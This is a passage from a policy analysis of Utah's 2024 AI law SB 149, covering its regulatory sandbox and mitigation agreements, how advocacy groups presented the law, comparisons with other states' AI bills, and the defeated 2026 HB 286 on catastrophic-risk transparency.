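The two programs are clearly of the same kind. ALEC calls the agreements "similar to regulatory sandboxes", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) calls Utah's program a sandbox outright. The main difference in 2024 was the kind of relief. SB 149's definition of mitigation starts with softer penalties for breaking rules that stay in force, rather than with suspending the rules. The difference isn't sharp, because the act also allows "other terms",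 and the Utah Legislature's copy of the sponsors' committee slides gives "limited exemptions from law" as an example.

SB 149 also filled two gaps in the universal sandbox's protections by requiring an agreement to specify the number and types of users and the company to show that it could meet its obligations. But SB 149 was less protective on restitution, because an agreement could set the terms on which users were owed it.

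A 2026 law moved the program closer to an ordinary sandbox. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or HB 320, defines a mitigation agreement as one that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere". It allows two extensions, so a trial can last three years, and it removes restitution from the listed terms. It also creates "joint interpretation agreements" to clarify how a law applies to a product. The office must now audit participants regularly. However, HB 320 repealed the section that required companies to report harmful incidents immediately, so that duty now depends on the office's rules and the individual agreement. These changes took effect on May 6, 2026, and don't show who designed the 2024 version.

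### Where the idea could have come from

The resemblance makes it very likely that somebody involved in SB 149 knew how sandboxes worked, but sandboxes were familiar in Utah government by 2024, so we can't tell from it who that was. Nick Hafen, who teaches legal technology at Brigham Young University, mentioned both the universal sandbox and the courts' legal services sandbox when TechBuzz News asked him about the new AI law.

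The Department of Commerce knew the sandbox model better than most because it had run the state's financial technology sandbox until the Utah Legislature's *Utah 2022 HB0243 Enrolled* (2022) repealed it. Cullimore had sat on a committee that recommended that sandbox. The Salt Lake Chamber, which testified for SB 149, and Silicon Slopes, which sponsored the June 2023 panel, had both backed the universal sandbox in 2021. Any of them could have suggested a sandbox for AI.

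One phrase in SB 149 is weak evidence that its drafters borrowed from an earlier sandbox law. The section on extensions refers to "the initial demonstration period", a term that the act doesn't define or use anywhere else. The universal sandbox statute has a business "demonstrate the offering" in its application, according to the copy in Counsel Stack's *Scope of the regulatory sandbox* (2026). But "demonstrate" is an ordinary word for a product trial, and the drafters could instead have taken it from the financial sandbox or another state's law.

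If the drafters worked from the universal sandbox, Libertas had some indirect influence, since it had helped to shape and present that program. The case for influence is weaker if they worked from the department's own financial sandbox, because the only evidence there is that Libertas supported the bill that created it. Neither would mean that the drafters took Libertas's advice in 2023.

Libertas may have given advice privately, and it had the expertise to do so. But two features of SB 149 seem to differ from what it was then asking for. Libertas had welcomed the 2022 merger of the financial and insurance sandboxes into the universal one, whereas SB 149 set up another specialized program outside the universal sandbox. Libertas was also complaining in 2024 that agencies could block sandbox applications. SB 149 makes the relevant agencies parties to each mitigation agreement, so an agency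 can apparently block an agreement by refusing to sign. Neither feature looks like Libertas's own idea, though it might have accepted both as part of a compromise.

The third possibility is that the department and the task force designed the laboratory themselves. Busse's remarks on agility suggest this, as do the learning agenda and the benchmarks, which go beyond the universal sandbox's reporting duties. Most likely, officials who already knew about sandboxes borrowed the model and adapted it to a technology they wanted to study before regulating, without needing Libertas to suggest it.

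### Records that could settle it

The most useful documents would be the department's emails and early drafts from June 2023 to January 2024, and Elder's drafting file. A message from Libertas proposing text that later appeared in the bill would show direct influence. A draft marked up from the universal sandbox statute would suggest that the drafters borrowed from that law, while a departmental memo setting out the learning agenda before anyone mentioned Libertas would suggest that the department designed it independently. An email from Libertas dated after January 25, 2024 would matter much less, since only a cross-reference changed after that.

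The task force's membership list and meeting notes would show whether anyone from Libertas took part or advised it. Recordings of the committee hearings and floor debates are already public, and Cullimore, Moss or Busse may have explained in them where the idea came from. The minutes name the speakers but include almost nothing of what they said. Libertas could also release its correspondence with the sponsors.

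## How did Libertas present SB 149, and was it a light-touch law?

Libertas praised SB 149 for its learning laboratory but didn't mention its disclosure duties or its rule against blaming AI. The law was lighter than the ones Libertas compared it with, though partly because those laws dealt with problems SB 149 doesn't address.

### What Libertas wrote

Libertas made its fullest case in November 2024, in an article by Devin McCormick, its technology policy analyst, and Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. In *Why Adversarial AI Laws Are the Wrong Move for America*, Loesel and McCormick (2024) begin with how common AI already is. Netflix uses it to recommend shows and Amazon to plan delivery routes, though few people would call Netflix an AI company. They argue that a law that defines AI loosely would therefore burden many ordinary businesses and worsen service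 for their customers. Some companies would move, as they say HP, Oracle and Tesla left California. Texas used to attract such companies but was considering strict rules itself, which they saw as an opportunity for Utah and Florida.

The article says Florida and Utah had shown that AI legislation needs "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer." Florida required disclaimers on AI-generated political content instead of banning it. Utah set up a laboratory to learn from companies how proposed rules would affect them.

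The article's opening examples don't fit the laws it criticizes very well. Colorado's act concerned decisions about things like jobs, housing and insurance, so it probably would not have covered a film recommendation. An Amazon program that screened job applicants would have been a better example. None of the three measures was in force when the article appeared, so its warning that companies would leave was only a prediction.

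SB 149 itself gets one sentence, which calls the laboratory a "three-year AI Innovation Lab". At publication, the laboratory was still due to expire in May 2025. The following March, four months later, legislators extended it to July 2027, which made the description roughly right. The writers may have expected an extension, but SB 149 didn't provide one.

A reader of the article would think that Utah had only decided to study AI. The article omits the disclosure duties, which is convenient because they fell on the kind of ordinary business it argues for protecting. It also omits the rule against blaming AI, which would have helped its argument because the rule relies on existing consumer law.

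Another Libertas writer, Garcia Quint, had already praised the law in similar terms. *AI is the Brush, Not the Artist* calls SB 149's laboratory and two Utah bills on sexual deepfakes an "appropriate, and specific response" to the problems AI causes. By contrast, it accuses California and Hawaii of "banning or significantly deterring all artificial intelligence development". This greatly exaggerates the situation, since many AI companies kept working in California.

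In *Utah’s sky-high tech ambitions are a bet worth making*, McCormick (2025) promotes the Office of AI Policy as a "regulatory safe-haven" where companies can test tools "without getting buried in lawsuits." This overstates the protection, because a mitigation agreement gives companies no general immunity from customers' lawsuits. McCormick also mentions that Utah job postings seeking AI skills rose by more than 250% in a year, but without figures for other states, this is weak evidence of the office's effect.

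### Colorado, Texas and California

A light-touch law relies mainly on existing law and on penalties for actual harm, and places few requirements on businesses before they release a product. SB 149 mostly fits that description.

| | Utah's SB 149 | Colorado's SB 24-205 | Texas's first draft | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Businesses that use generative AI with the public | Developers and businesses using AI for important decisions about people | Developers and businesses using "high-risk" AI | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train |
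| Duties before release | None for most products | Risk assessments and steps to prevent discrimination | "Prior conformity assessments", followed by audits | A written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for breaking an order | $20,000 per violation | $100,000 | A share of the cost of training the model |
| Outcome | Legislators narrowed the disclosure duties in 2025 | The attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement in April 2026 | Legislators passed a narrower bill in 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

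These measures had different purposes. Colorado's act would have required an employer that used software to reject job applicants to assess the software's risks and take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. The Texas draft, filed as HB 1709, would have let people appeal harmful decisions made by such software, according to Fortune (2025). SB 149 gives applicants neither protection, although older laws against discrimination still apply. It was cheaper for employers partly because it did not address these decisions.

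SB 1047 was narrower than its critics suggested, since it targeted disasters caused by the largest models. It would have required developers to write and follow their own safety plans, not to get a license from the state, although Chilson and Sievert (2024) wrote in *Utah is leading the way with AI. Regulators should take note* that it would make developers "get government permission" before building certain advanced tools.

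SB 149 was not light in every respect, because its fines for failing to disclose AI don't depend on harm. A clinic that hid its chatbot from forty patients could owe up to $100,000, the same figure that Loesel and McCormick cite against Texas. But the clinic could have complied by adding a line of text, which is far less work than an assessment and regular audits.

Texas and Colorado have since moved toward lighter rules. Texas passed HB 149, which bans particular uses of AI, such as inciting crime or identifying people biometrically without consent, according to EdTX's *AI Legislation from the 89th Legislative Session* (2025). Some free-market critics still thought the bill was too restrictive. While it was before the Texas Senate, a writer in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that it would cost more than $25 million and create 20 state jobs.

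Colorado's legislators first delayed their act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. In May, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original act, backed a bill to repeal and rewrite almost all of it. According to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*, the new bill dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. Businesses would have to disclose that they were using automated decision-making, but would have to give details only if someone asked within 30 days of an adverse decision. That is closer to Utah's approach, though people could still correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

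Libertas could fairly say that broad AI laws had proved hard to put into practice. But Colorado's business groups and AI companies had fought the act from the start, so the retreat may reflect their influence as much as the act's quality.

### Allies and outside observers

Libertas was one of several groups that presented SB 149 this way. Neil Chilson, who wrote the June 2024 article with Stafford Palmieri Sievert, is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, another Utah organization. He and Sievert called the law "incremental and humble" and, unlike McCormick, mentioned that it applies existing law to abuses of AI. When Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal AI sandbox in September 2025, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, Chris Koopman, said Cruz's bill reflected Utah's influence, PYMNTS reported.

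A February 2025 opinion article in Deseret News based half of its argument on the rule against blaming AI. It argued that punishing businesses for real harm gives them a reason to check their AI's answers, without the paperwork that small companies struggle to afford. It didn't mention the disclosure duties either.

Governor Cox made a more moderate claim. He and Busse described a model that "protects the public interest without getting in the way of progress" and presented it as a middle ground.

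The American Legislative Exchange Council went furthest and turned the law into a model bill for other states. In an article praising SB 149's sponsors, ALEC calls Utah's disclosure rules "reasonable" and approves of putting responsibility on the people using AI instead of the developers of general-purpose models. But ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* omits the general disclosure duties, which Libertas also left out, and the rule against blaming AI. It copies the part of SB 149 that Libertas praised, which includes the office, the laboratory and the mitigation agreements, often word for word. It also adds a review of existing rules that might obstruct AI.

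Observers with less at stake broadly agree that the law is light. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that catalogs AI laws, calls Utah's approach "lighter-touch" in *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*, citing its emphasis on building the state's own expertise rather than on broad duties for companies. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview* describes Utah's 2024 AI laws as "not revolutionary" and as a middle ground that most state policymakers were taking.

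### What the laboratory has produced

The laboratory's clearest result so far is a stricter law. The Utah Office of AI Policy chose AI and mental health as its first subject. In 2024 it surveyed licensed professionals, held a listening tour and convened panels. Its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) told legislators that the office was already working on the wording of a bill. In March 2025 the Legislature passed HB 452, which restricts advertising by mental health chatbots and sets privacy and disclosure rules for them.

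This is roughly how the sponsors had said the program would work, with study first and a narrow law afterwards. But HB 452 can't have relied much on a trial, because the office signed its first mitigation agreement, with the mental health company ElizaChat, on December 2, 2024, only about three months before the bill passed.

TechBuzz News (2024) reported that ElizaChat was developing an app that schools could offer to teenagers to help them manage emotions, improve relationships and set goals. The company worried that a conversation might drift into therapy, which requires a license. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement gives ElizaChat 30 days to correct the problem if that happens by accident. It also requires the company to have a procedure for bringing in a trusted adult in severe cases.

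The second agreement, with Dentacor, covers AI that helps diagnose dental conditions. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists these two agreements and a third, with the health technology company Doctronic. The office signed the Doctronic agreement in October 2025 and announced it on January 6, 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

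Doctronic's agreement goes much further than ElizaChat's. For one year, the state will not enforce professional licensing rules against the company when its AI decides whether to renew prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs. Patients can have a prescription renewed without a doctor's decision, but must still see a doctor for a new drug. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the agreement waives no other laws, so Doctronic still has to protect patients' health data.

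These terms show what the state was willing to allow, not whether the trials worked. For Doctronic, the important figures would be how often its AI renewed a prescription that a doctor would have stopped, and how many patients avoided running out of medicine. In October 2026, Utah announced further health care pilots covering prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outsiders will assess them, which should make the results more credible than a company's own reports.

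Legislators changed the program again in 2026 through HB 320, which passed the Senate 28–0. The bill allows longer trials, requires regular audits, and changes one of the laboratory's purposes from encouraging AI "development" to encouraging its "responsible deployment" (Utah Legislature, 2026). The office must now report every agreement to legislators each year, and each agreement must state what the company has to tell consumers. However, a limit on the number of users, which the 2024 act required, is now optional.

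The 2026 bill left the July 2027 expiration date in place. The bill allows trials of up to three years, but under the current law a company that signed an agreement the day HB 320 took effect could have just under 14 months. Legislators will have to renew the program in the 2027 session if they want anyone to use the full three years.

### Objections

One objection is that few companies take part. By January 2026, after 20 months, the office had announced three mitigation agreements, which is evidence against the idea that state rules were holding back large numbers of AI companies. But in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, which looked back on the first year, the director said that the office was "just getting started", and the 2026 pilots lend this some support. One agreement can also matter a great deal if it shows that a licensing rule is unnecessary, and the office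 did much of its work on HB 452 without a completed trial.

The Foundation for American Innovation supports the program but warns that the office may favor some firms over their competitors because it negotiates with one company at a time, and that the paperwork limits how many it can handle. The foundation suggests moving to standards under which any company that met them would qualify. For prescription renewals, the state might set a maximum error rate and admit every product that stayed below it. But officials would first need enough data to choose the rate, which is a reason to start with a few closely watched companies.

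The cost of even light duties is a smaller concern, because the 2025 amendments removed much of the burden that Cullimore had called too onerous for salons and barber shops. Most businesses can meet the remaining duties cheaply, and the cost of a label seems a poor reason to hide the use of AI from a patient.

The more serious objection is that SB 149 does almost nothing about severe risks from the most advanced models. It regulates businesses that use AI with the public and doesn't require developers to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or escape human control. Chilson and Sievert defended this restraint in 2024 by calling the concerns behind California's bill "purely hypothetical". But waiting for actual harm makes more sense for a misleading chatbot, where the state can order a refund, than for a disaster that kills dozens of people.

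### The fight over HB 286

Utah's legislators argued over this gap in 2026. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. Its main duties would have applied to companies that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. Only a handful of companies would have been covered, none of them ordinary Utah businesses.

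Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would require each company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Each company would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. Companies with popular chatbots likely to attract minors would need a child protection plan as well. Companies would have to report safety incidents to the Office of AI Policy within 15 days, and tell police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill would also protect employees who report dangers.

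HB 286 was not light-touch in the same sense as SB 149, because a company could break it without harming anyone. Its supporters still thought it modest. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (Washington Examiner, 2026) pointed out that the bill created no new agency and no private right to sue. Fiefia said in the House that a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life after its developer rushed the product out. His office claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

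Libertas appears to have opposed it. WritingPartners' *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) reproduces a bill tracker that listed the institute as "Oppose" on February 10, with the Utah PTA and Parents United in support. The tracker gives no reasons. Opposition would be consistent with McCormick's arguments against duties before release, but his complaint about burdens on ordinary businesses fits poorly because so few companies are covered.

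The White House's opposition mattered more. Its February 12 memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026), called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. PYMNTS (2026) reported that the memo went to Cullimore, SB 149's sponsor and by then the Senate majority leader. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wanted to avoid 50 different state regimes but had said that the administration would not push back on "kid safety", according to the newsletter Model Republic. HB 286 covered both child safety and catastrophic risk, and the memo made no exception for child safety.

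A few days later, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside. It never received a final vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead on March 6. Utah Public Radio reported that House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the proposal.

Legislators therefore expanded the laboratory and dropped HB 286 in the same session. But in September 2026, Governor Cox called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, two of HB 286's main features. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that Cox wanted Congress to set a national framework, while President Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX".
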